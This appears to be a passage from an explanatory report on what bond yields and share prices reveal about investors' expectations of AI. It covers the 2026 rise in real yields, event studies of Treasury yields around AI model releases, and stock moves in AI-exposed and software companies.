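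Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, thinks bond investors may be anticipating higher productivity from AI. In an interview, he offered this as a neglected, more positive explanation for rising yields (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). The journalist Matthew Klein also favours growth as the explanation, but his argument doesn't depend on AI. US incomes and spending are growing by about 7% a year in dollar terms, so yields still look low to him (Klein 2026, *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*). If expected growth from AI is responsible, yields should fall when investors lose confidence in AI and rise when the technology improves.

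According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations. They consider inflation and government deficits more important.

Other economists doubt that AI raises interest rates at all. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO sees little empirical support for the idea that AI raises the neutral rate, the short-term real rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Kevin Warsh argued before becoming Federal Reserve chair that AI would expand output enough to allow lower interest rates without higher inflation.

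The Kent Clark Center (2026) asked economists in February 2026 how the AI boom would affect the neutral rate over the next two years, and received 44 answers. Almost 60% expected a negligible effect, of less than 0.2 percentage points, according to a press report quoted in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. An economist could agree with the majority and still expect AI to raise rates a great deal in the 2030s, so the poll is weak evidence of what a 30-year bond should yield.

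Another possible explanation is that companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. The largest cloud computing companies, or "hyperscalers", such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute told Robertson that the resulting competition for capital is "relatively unprecedented in recent times". When many borrowers want money at once, they have to offer lenders higher yields, and the government has to match them to sell its own bonds. If this is the cause, yields should rise while the building boom lasts and fall back if it stops.

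A rough calculation suggests a moderate effect. At the pace of the first seven and a half months, the hyperscalers would issue about $350 billion of bonds in 2026, $240 billion more than the year before. The increase is about 0.8% of US GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate by Thomas Laubach that long-term real rates rise by about a quarter of a percentage point when the projected government deficit grows by 1% of GDP. If corporate borrowing has the same effect, the extra bonds would add about 0.2 points, compared with the 0.7-point rise in the ten-year real yield between late February and August. The full effect may be larger, because bonds are only part of the financing and companies that spend their own cash on data centres have less to lend to others.

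### Deficits and central banks

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) uses national data on saving and investment to argue that the US government's deficit, rather than AI, is the main cause. The deficit is running at about 6% of GDP, or $1.9 trillion, more than five times the hyperscalers' projected bond sales. Brooks accepts that companies are borrowing more, but says their net borrowing is far below its level in the technology boom around 2000, while the government's is large by historical standards.

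That earlier boom also weakens Brooks's argument. When the 30-year real yield peaked at 4.40%, the US government expected budget surpluses so large that it stopped issuing 30-year TIPS in 2001. Real yields can evidently be high during a technology boom without large deficits, though the thin TIPS market at the time makes the comparison imprecise.

The rise in real yields is also hard to explain through deficits alone because it was so large and fast. The ten-year real yield rose by 1.2 percentage points between its low of 1.72% on 27 February 2026, recorded in ConvexTrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, and early December. By Laubach's estimate, investors would have had to raise their forecasts of the annual deficit by almost 5% of GDP in nine months to produce that rise. Brooks thinks investors are demanding compensation for the risk that public debt is getting out of control. This could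 explain the rise, since such fears can grow suddenly even if deficit forecasts barely change. They should mostly affect the yields of very long bonds, and they should persist when AI shares fall.

Investors also expect the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term interest rate. On 12 November, futures prices implied a nearly 70% chance of two increases by the end of January, up from 11% a week earlier, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). The war with Iran raised energy prices, which added to inflation, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the war began.

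Expected rate rises should increase yields on short bonds most. If investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep the short-term rate one point higher for two years and then reverse the increase, the two-year yield would rise by one point, the ten-year yield by 0.2 points and the 30-year yield by less than 0.1. The two-year Treasury yield actually rose by 1.35 points, from 3.49% in late February (Trading Economics, *United States 10 Year TIPS Yield*) to 4.84% on 12 November, while the ten-year yield rose by 1.01 points. Two years of higher rates alone would have raised the ten-year yield by less than 0.3 points, so investors must also expect higher rates later on or want more compensation for holding long bonds.

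Max Kitson, a strategist at Barclays, says in Robertson's article that real yields have also risen because central banks have stopped buying bonds. Their purchases held yields down, which helps explain why the ten-year real yield was below −1% in 2021. The end of the purchases should raise long-term bond yields in many countries, and British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade in August 2026. But it doesn't explain well why yields began to rise sharply in late February, years after the large pandemic purchases.

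### Building data centres is a bet on AI too

If hyperscaler borrowing turns out to explain part of the rise, AI expectations would still have contributed, because companies borrow for data centres when they expect customers to pay for computing power. Citadel Securities' *Some Macro Thoughts AI Will Displace…The Fed's View of Neutral* puts AI investment at about $650 billion for the year and says spending on this scale raises the neutral rate by increasing the demand for funds.

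However, data centre spending raises rates through a different mechanism from the one in the interest rate equation. In the equation, households that expect to be richer save less, which reduces the supply of funds and can raise rates even if nobody builds anything yet. Data centres raise rates because of what a few companies are spending now. This can happen even if the households and funds that buy those companies' bonds have never heard of AGI, as long as they believe that a borrower such as Amazon will repay them.

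The two mechanisms also respond to different outcomes. A data centre may be a good investment even if AI only takes revenue from older software firms. A growing fear of extinction would give savers a reason to spend, but it wouldn't encourage Meta to build data centres. Heavy borrowing therefore shows that some executives expect large AI revenues within the life of their equipment, but it is weak evidence about explosive growth and no evidence about catastrophe.

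### When AI shares fell

AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, which gave economists a chance to compare the explanations. If AI had raised yields, through either growth or borrowing, bad news about AI should have lowered them.

Worries about AI apparently lowered long-term yields in October. On the 15th, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% and the 30-year yield by 0.10 to 5.43%, even though two inflation reports had come in above expectations, which would normally raise yields. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, links the fall to worries about data centres. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy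 returns, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. Yardeni thinks investors lowered their growth forecasts, and that stronger growth explains most of the earlier rise in yields.

A simpler explanation for the fall in yields is that investors who sell falling shares often move the money into Treasury bonds for safety, which lowers yields. MarketWatch described October's bond rally this way. A scare about banks or a war might have had the same effect, so the fall in yields does not show that AI had raised them.

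*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) examines the first week of November, when AI shares fell again after the US midterm elections and investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. It uses a forward rate, which is the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for a loan starting at a later date. With the ten-year yield at 4.94% and the 20-year yield at 5.36%, for example, the implied rate for the second ten years is about 5.8%. Two- and ten-year yields fell that week but this forward rate did not, so Brooks concludes that deficits, not AI, had pushed up long-term yields.

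Brooks adds a smaller piece of evidence from the jobs report at the end of the week. Employers had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points. He argues that if growth depended heavily on AI, the yield should have risen by less than it usually does after such a surprise, because the week had brought bad news about AI.

One week is a small sample, and the jobs report pushed yields up that week. The Treasury's decision around the same time not to cut its auctions of long-term bonds yet may also have raised them. Brooks's use of the forward rate also limits what he can detect. If AI adds to growth only in the next ten years, it should affect ten-year yields but not rates for the following decade. Similarly, in the simple formula, a lower chance of AGI before 2036 would raise the prices of ten- and 20-year bonds by the same proportion,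 so the forward rate between them would not change. The 30-year yield, which includes the first ten years, did fall that week, and Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) reports that this was its fifth weekly fall in a row.

Both Brooks and Yardeni used ordinary yields, which can hide changes in real yields. The ten-year yield was 4.94% on both 30 October and 27 November, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website. Between those dates, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.60% to 2.79%, while the compensation investors required for inflation fell by the same amount. Real yields thus rose during November's AI scare, although they had fallen during October's. Oil had become cheaper in November and investors expected a stricter Federal Reserve, and either could easily outweigh the effect of AI news. Some investors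 also moved from TIPS to ordinary Treasury bonds because ordinary bonds are easier to sell in a crisis, and this shift raises real yields for reasons unrelated to growth.

Adding up many events is more reliable, because coincidences tend to cancel out. Christensen and Rudebusch did this with four estimates of the neutral rate that they derived from bond prices, each of which had risen about one percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021. The changes in the three days around each of 52 news items about US government finances added up to only about 20% of the rise. They think even that is probably an overestimate, because they selected events generously. News from the Federal Reserve's meetings accounted for none of the rise, and the estimates fell around releases of new AI models.

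These results count against all three explanations, and the two economists call the rise a puzzle. But their data end in September 2025, before the steepest part of the increase in real yields. Their method also misses beliefs that change gradually without any single piece of news, as investors' views of AI or public debt might.

### Is the rise large enough for AGI?

The ten-year real yield has risen by about 1.7 percentage points since January 2023. If AI caused the whole rise, which is a generous assumption, the simple formula implies a 15% chance of AGI within ten years. On the same assumption, the 30-year real yield's rise of 1.55 points by August 2026 implies a 37% chance within thirty years. These are upper estimates unless investors in 2023 already expected AGI or something else has since pulled yields down.

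If AI instead accounts for a fifth of the ten-year yield's rise since February 2026, as ING estimates, it has added about a quarter of a percentage point. That corresponds to a 2.4% chance of AGI within ten years, or to ordinary growth being between a quarter and half a percentage point faster, depending on how strongly real rates respond to growth. Such an increase in growth would not require AGI, and it is close to what Olivier Blanchard told the Clark Center he expected from AI.

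Comparing yields across maturities can also show when investors expect AGI. In the simple formula, the extra yield on a bond is roughly the average yearly chance of AGI over the bond's life. A steady chance of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to yields at every maturity. If all the risk falls within the next ten years, the ten-year yield should rise three times as much as the 30-year yield, because the same total risk is averaged over a third of the time. If AGI cannot arrive for ten years, only bonds with maturities over ten years should be affected.

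Until the spring of 2026, long-term real yields rose more than shorter-term ones, the opposite of what the shortest AGI timelines imply. Between January 2023 and May 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.75 percentage points and the 30-year by 1.31. In the year to 25 February 2026, the five-year real yield fell by 0.33 points while the 30-year rose by 0.25, according to Trading Economics. Investors who increasingly expected AGI before 2030 should have been selling five-year bonds as well. Worries about public debt fit this period better, as does a belief that AI will transform the economy only after the mid-2030s.

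Shorter-term real yields then began to catch up with longer-term ones. Between May and September, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.60 percentage points, from 2.04% to 2.64% (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*), while the 20-year rose by 0.42 points, from 2.50% to 2.92% (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*). The direction of this change fits an expectation of AGI soon, but investors who expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates would have produced the same pattern.

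Even at 2.95%, the ten-year real yield looks far too low to reflect a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years. Such a chance would add about 6.9 percentage points in the simple formula, so the yield without AI would have to be about −4%. The lowest monthly average since 2003 was −1.07%, in August 2021, when central banks were still buying bonds on a large scale.

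## How do bond yields move when new AI models come out?

Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell when impressive new AI models came out, whereas standard theory predicts that good news about AI raises interest rates. They used an event study, which measures how prices move around dated news. AI's part in several years of rising yields is hard to isolate because so much else was happening, but other news distorts an event study only if it repeatedly arrives on the same dates as the model releases.

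### Thirty release dates

The two economists studied bonds rather than shares because the price of a safe bond does not depend on any company's profits. The July 2026 version of their paper covers the flagship models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Models from these four companies most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The paper lists 31 releases, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They fall on 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

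For each release, Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before to 30 trading days after, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. They started before the release because information leaks. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Many of these windows overlap. On 6 August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was one day old and OpenAI's GPT-5 was one day away. A simple average would count that day's change in yields in full for both models. The economists therefore used a regression that divides each day's change among all the releases nearby:

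Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t).

Here Δy(t) is the change in a bond's yield on day t, and j is the number of trading days from a release to day t. Each α(j) is the typical effect j trading days from a release, and ε(t) is everything else that moved yields. The sum for 6 August 2025 has three terms: α(1) for Claude Opus 4.1, α(−1) for GPT-5 and α(20) for xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July. Adding up the estimated effects from α(−30) to α(30) gives the typical change over the whole window.

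Yields move every day, so some change would appear around any set of dates. To test whether the change around the actual release dates was unusual, the economists drew 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the actual releases, and ran the regression on each set. This permutation test assumes that release dates are random within a year, which would be wrong if one company's release prompts its rivals to hurry theirs.

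They also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real release dates but shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The test allows for clustered releases, but it assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so they excluded every model released after 7 July 2025.

### The falls follow good news

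When new AI models came out, Treasury yields fell on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and they were still lower 30 trading days after the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Because a new model can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. It asks when a single AI system will pass a set of tests, including an adversarial Turing test and a test of general robotic ability. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13, and yields fell clearly only around the releases where it moved earlier.

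The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if releases had no effect on yields. They are corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Test and window | All 30 releases | Forecast moved earlier (17) | Forecast moved later (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
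| Time-shift, 15 days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift, 30 days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fall around good news is fairly strong in the shorter window, where the probability of chance was 3% or less in both tests, but weaker in the longer one. The link between the size of the forecast change and the fall in yields was also stronger in the shorter window. With 15 days on each side, ten-year TIPS yields fell more around releases that brought the Metaculus date further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.61. With 30 days on each side, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance. There is therefore better evidence that yields fall around good releases than that they stay down for six weeks.

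### Slower growth, or less chance of an extreme outcome

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a model much like the interest rate equation, in which a single household represents the whole economy. To exclude short-term influences, they look at the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for the period 10 to 20 years ahead. The average release lowered these rates by about 0.098 percentage points compared with an ordinary date.

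In the equation, the real interest rate includes m, the annual chance of extinction, and γg, risk aversion times expected growth. The economists broaden m to include the arrival of a post-scarcity economy. If m accounts for the whole change, each release lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. If growth accounts for all of it and γ is 2, expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points. Both could also have contributed.

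Greater uncertainty would also lower interest rates, but it would lower rates for 20 years ahead more than rates for 11 years ahead, because its effect grows with the time horizon. The two fell by about the same amount, so the economists conclude that uncertainty played little part.

They also compared ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS that pay on the same date. If the only change had been that investors worried less about extinction, both prices would have risen by the same proportion. At maturities of nine years or more, ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation in the long run. A lower chance of an extreme outcome therefore can't fully explain the price changes, though it could still explain the fall in real yields.

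The estimates become hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so an investor who expected 2% a year before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5%. Alternatively, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Unless other news raised that chance in the meantime, it must have started at 2.93% or more, or about 26% per decade. A chance that high would alone have added almost three points to long-term real interest rates, but the 30-year real yield was only about 1.4% in January 2023. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and turn to other explanations.

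### How the conclusion changed

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in the first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI*. They studied only releases from 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by almost 12 basis points on average. They ended the abstract by suggesting that new models "may have fueled pessimism about the direction of these effects".

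The September 2025 version used medians instead of averages to reduce the effect of a few extreme dates, and its abstract no longer included the remark about pessimism. Andrews and Farboodi had also begun to look at Metaculus forecasts. The predicted arrival of a weak form of AGI moved earlier around the releases, but the predicted arrival of a more demanding form did not.

Some readers took the 2025 results to mean that markets don't believe in transformative AI. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* presented them as a possible sign that investors doubt AI will do much for American living standards.

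A consistent reaction in either direction suggests that investors think AI matters beyond the technology industry, because investors who thought it irrelevant to the wider economy would have no reason to buy or sell Treasury bonds when a new chatbot came out. The 2026 version reaches this conclusion, which shows little about whether investors expect AI to make people richer or poorer. It also doesn't show that they expect AGI, since a modest effect on growth or government finances could also move bond yields.

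The 2026 version covers 30 releases, up from 15 in the earlier averages, and its estimated effect per release is about half as large, 0.098 points compared with 0.208. The economists also changed some of the dates, moving Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024 and Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025. A company may announce a model weeks before most people can use it, so there is often no single correct date. Yields still fell around the revised dates, which is reassuring, but choices like these can easily affect p-values with only 30 events.

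### Why good news might lower yields

If investors took the 17 releases as good news, the single-household model implies, oddly, that faster progress in AI made them expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Other economists have proposed ways that yields could fall while growth expectations rise.

**Safer government finances.** *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) starts from the fact that the US government must eventually repay its debt out of taxes. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. The paper cites Congressional Budget Office estimates that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Treasury buyers are therefore betting on growth, knowingly or not.

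They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points, even after allowing for the higher real interest rates faster growth brings. Elsewhere in the same post, they give the fall in yields as about one point. Around the 17 releases they examined, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By their calculation, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only a little over 0.01 points per release to explain that fall, which is far easier to believe than the numbers from the single-household model.

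The explanation holds only if investors see Treasury bonds as risky and Congress does not give away the extra revenue. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors already see the bonds as risky, because Treasuries sell off on bad news about government finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

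If the government becomes safer, insurance against its default should get cheaper, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year default insurance. Corporate spreads narrowed slightly around the good releases and widened around the disappointing ones. These results count against the explanation but don't rule it out. AI news may also make companies safer, which would hide a change in the government's risk. Lustig and his co-authors also expect most of the benefit to come through lower inflation and a smaller premium for holding long bonds, and default insurance doesn't measure either well.

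**More saving by the wealthy.** Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. In his model, the long-run interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the wealth of capital owners and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 1 to 1.5, the interest rate falls from 2% to 1.6%. Workers need not lose, because their wages rise even though their share of income shrinks.

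In an early 2026 abstract, Caballero said that the growing wealth of capital owners lowers the return they require. In the July 2026 version, interest rates first rise while companies rush to build, and fall only once the capital is in place. Good news should then raise short-term yields and lower long-term ones. Contrary to that prediction, TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities around the good releases.

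In Caleb Maresca's model, the gains from AI bypass the worried wage earners who buy safe bonds, so news of faster progress should lower yields even if total growth speeds up. This matches the direction of the falls, but perhaps not their size. Maresca calls the effect on yields "muted" in the abstract on Marginal Revolution, so thirty falls of about ten basis points each would add up to too large a drop unless most of them soon reversed.

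Caballero and Maresca both assume in their models that AI enriches shareholders, so one might expect share prices to rise on the same news. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved about as much around releases as around random dates. This is only weak evidence against the two models, because shares are so volatile that a 1% rise over several weeks would be hard to detect.

### Open and closed models

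Nearly all the models in this research were closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it elsewhere. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 23 open and 24 closed models, adding releases from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba and open models from Google and OpenAI.

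Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. TIPS yields moved in the same directions, but by less. Björkegren found that the average change across all 47 models was close to zero.

The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two groups than for the rise around open releases, which in several of his tests he could not clearly distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference does not appear to arise because open models tend to be less capable or because Chinese companies make many of them. He found no meaningful difference when he divided the releases by performance or by distance from the best model available, or when he compared Chinese open models with others.

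This makes it harder to explain the falls by growth alone, since open and closed models use similar technology. If investors bought Treasury bonds because AI would improve government finances, an impressive open model should have lowered yields too. Explanations based on who gets the money fit the evidence better. A closed model brings profits to a few companies and their shareholders, while an open one spreads the gains and lets many more firms invest in AI, and they may need to borrow to do so. Björkegren mentions both possibilities but doesn't choose between them, and he accepts that markets may have moved around the release dates for unrelated reasons.

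Also unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. This may be because he pooled open and closed models, whose effects could cancel out. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the good releases, but the result was less significant.

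### How reliable is the result?

The windows overlap so much that few ordinary days remain for comparison. In 2025, which had 16 of the 30 release dates, the average trading day had between three and four releases within six weeks of it. The regression can separate their effects only if every release has the same effect the same number of days from its date. That is unlikely when the list includes both GPT-4 and Grok 4.1. The economists call their method an imperfect solution.

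Yields also start to fall early, 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to leaks. Leaks do happen, but the documented ones came closer to release. METR had early access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, and Björkegren notes that a betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move four days before the release. Rumours about a model's quality may circulate for longer. Still, a fall that begins two or three weeks before the news could also have another cause.

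Other news certainly affected yields in some of the windows. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out, and investors bought Treasury bonds for safety. Three more releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when real yields were dropping from their October high. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields always fell around the good releases, though leaving out some sets made the fall statistically insignificant. For long bonds, the fall remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew their random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. One or two coincidences therefore can't explain the fall, but a larger number might.

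If releases bring important news, yields should move more than usual around them, in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi expected to find this, but in the 2025 versions the movements were of ordinary size and more often downward. This would be a strange response to major news, though many pieces of mildly good news might produce it.

It is also unclear why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 "bad" releases were actually mildly good news. They cite another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. But it had been above 95% since autumn 2023, which left little room to rise, and it changed around only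 four of the 13. Their explanation is reasonable but rests on very few events.

### Falling around releases while rising over the years

Yields can fall every time a model comes out and still rise over several years, because other forces move them between releases. One is investment in data centres, though Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that weaker investment in housing is offsetting its effect for now. An event study of model releases would mostly miss the effect of data-centre investment, because companies tend to announce their spending plans with their financial results and sell bonds when it suits them.

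The sizes of these moves are harder to reconcile with the overall change in yields. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered the ten-year real yield by 0.1 percentage points, the total drop would have been three points. But the yield rose by about 0.4 points between January 2023 and late February 2026, so other factors would have had to raise it by about 3.4 points. Björkegren saw the same puzzle in the 2025 results, which implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points.

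The falls may not last, since the longest window ends six weeks after a release and yields could recover after that. Investors may also become more optimistic about AI growth between releases, as research results and company announcements appear, in which case the release dates would give a misleading picture of how their beliefs changed overall. Andrews and Farboodi considered this in 2025 and saw no obvious reason why AI news should push investors' beliefs in one direction on release dates and in the other direction at other times. The true effect may also be much smaller than the estimate, as often happens when a small sample produces a striking result.

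The last model release in the study was in December 2025, before the steepest rise in yields, so the results can't show how bond investors reacted to the more capable models released during that rise.

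## Do share prices show that investors expect AI to disrupt companies?

Share prices show that investors expect AI to move profits between companies, but investors have changed their minds about who will lose. In late 2022 they bid up shares in companies whose staff did work that ChatGPT could speed up. In early 2026 they sold off shares in software companies because AI might do the same work for less.

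Most of this does not show up in a share index. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that in late February 2026 software shares were a third below their recent peak, yet the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025. Andrews and Farboodi saw nothing unusual in the index around model releases, perhaps because gains and losses cancelled out in the same way.

### Comparing companies

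The same change in a share price can come from a change in expected profits or in the discount rate, as in the earlier example of the $20 company whose payments grow by 3% a year.

Comparing two companies helps to separate these explanations. A lower discount rate raises both share prices, but news that AI can draft contracts mainly affects a company that employs many lawyers. Economists therefore often study a long-short portfolio, which holds shares in one group of companies and short positions of equal value in another. Taking a short position means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. The portfolio gains only if the first group does better than the second.

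The method works less well if the groups differ in other ways. A company whose payments grow by 5% a year is worth $33.33 at a discount rate of 8% and $50 at 7%, a gain of 50%, while the company growing at 3% gains only 25%. The companies most affected by AI are often fast-growing technology companies, so a fall in interest rates can look like good news about AI.

### The companies that gained from ChatGPT

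In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues measured how much of each company's work ChatGPT could speed up. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo score 19,265 tasks from a database of US occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5.

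An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, and a company's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people work in each. A company with half its staff in an occupation scoring 0.6 and half in one scoring 0.1 would score 0.35, which was also the average across the 2,518 companies in the study. Among the largest US companies, IBM had the highest score, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS were near the bottom.

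The economists sorted the companies into five groups by score, then bought the top group and sold the bottom one short. Between 30 November and 14 December 2022, the portfolio gained 0.44% a day after they adjusted for market-wide movements, or almost 5% over the eleven trading days. The gap between the two groups did not close afterwards, and it widened again when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, as Schubert explained in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026).

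Investors apparently expected companies to save on wages and keep the savings. The effect on share prices was 75% larger when AI could do the core tasks of a company's jobs, and so could more easily replace people. Companies with more data of their own also gained more. Job advertisements later fell most for occupations with high scores, while analysts raised their earnings forecasts for the companies that employed people in those occupations.

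The study's main weakness is that it covers a single event. On the day ChatGPT came out, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, signalled slower increases in interest rates, and technology shares jumped. The daily gap falls to 0.35% after adjusting for five standard influences on share returns instead of the market alone, according to Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*. But Eisfeldt and colleagues also found the gap when comparing companies within the same industry, and it remained when they left out the technology sector, so interest rates are unlikely to explain all of it.

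A 5% higher price is also a modest change, which suggests that investors expected AI to be a useful office tool. For the company worth $20, it would mean payments 5% higher for ever, or growth of 3.24% a year instead of 3%.

Investors may also have been slow to price it. The first version of Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that the gap kept widening for several weeks and exceeded 9% by the end of March 2023. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures exposure by how closely a company's share price moves with AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. Buying the most exposed companies and selling the least exposed earned 0.604% a week, which compounds to about 37% a year. Excluding the weeks of major model releases, the strategy still earned 0.343% a week.

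If prices had fully reflected AI's growth from the start, only extra risk or luck could explain such returns. Both are possible, because OpenRouter has existed only since 2023 and AI did exceptionally well over the period. But investors may also have repeatedly underestimated AI, as most forecasters did.

### The fall in software shares

By 2026 many investors saw AI as a threat to companies that sell office software. On 30 January Anthropic released 11 free plugins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. Within a week, a fund that holds US software shares was 32% below its September 2025 peak, and software companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value (Dubach, in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) puts the loss since 28 January at about $1 trillion, so half of the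 decline may have happened in under two weeks.

Citrini Research caused another shock when it published a scenario in which AI first raises profits, then leaves so many office workers without good jobs that consumer spending weakens. On 23 February IBM's shares fell by 13%. Of the large companies in the ChatGPT study, IBM had the most work that AI could speed up.

Investors learned fairly little from either publication. The plugins were small files for a product that was still a preview and ran only on Apple computers. Citrini presented its post as a scenario, not a forecast, and had no new data, so anyone could have made the same argument months earlier. The plugins showed that a leading AI developer was willing to compete with software companies for their customers, which had been less certain before. Still, most of the February fall seems to have come from investors belatedly taking a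 known possibility seriously.

But a small change in expectations can cause a fall of a third. The company growing at 5% a year would lose a third of its value if investors lowered their growth forecast to 3.5%. Nobody can forecast a software company's growth over several decades that precisely, so a persuasive argument can change the price a lot without any new facts.

Software shares later recovered, and by 6 October they had reached their highest level of 2026. A sharp rise in earnings forecasts helped, and several analysts concluded that fears of AI disruption had been largely overstated (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). A week later, Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reported that a software fund had gained 41% since April. A gain of that size does not fully reverse a 32% fall, which requires a gain of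 47%.

Investors may have overreacted in February. The recovery suggests that they had feared a quick collapse, or that they use near-term earnings as a guide to the distant future. Good earnings in 2026 are weak evidence that customers will still buy the same software in 2035, and analysts' earnings forecasts usually cover only the next few years, so neither should have done much to reassure investors who were worried about the 2030s.

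Vivek Arya of Bank of America found it odd that, during the sell-off, investors sold hyperscalers because AI might not earn enough to pay for the data centres, and software companies because AI would destroy them. Dubach argues that both cannot be true. But a share price is an average over possible futures, so both fears can lower prices even though they can't both come true in full. Suppose a data centre owner and a software company each trade at $100, until investors begin to see even odds that AI succeeds or disappoints. The data centre owner would be worth $120 if AI succeeds and $60 if it disappoints, while the software company would be worth $50 or $110. Their prices should then fall to $90 and $80. It could also be bad for both companies if AI were excellent but so cheap that its customers got most of the benefit.

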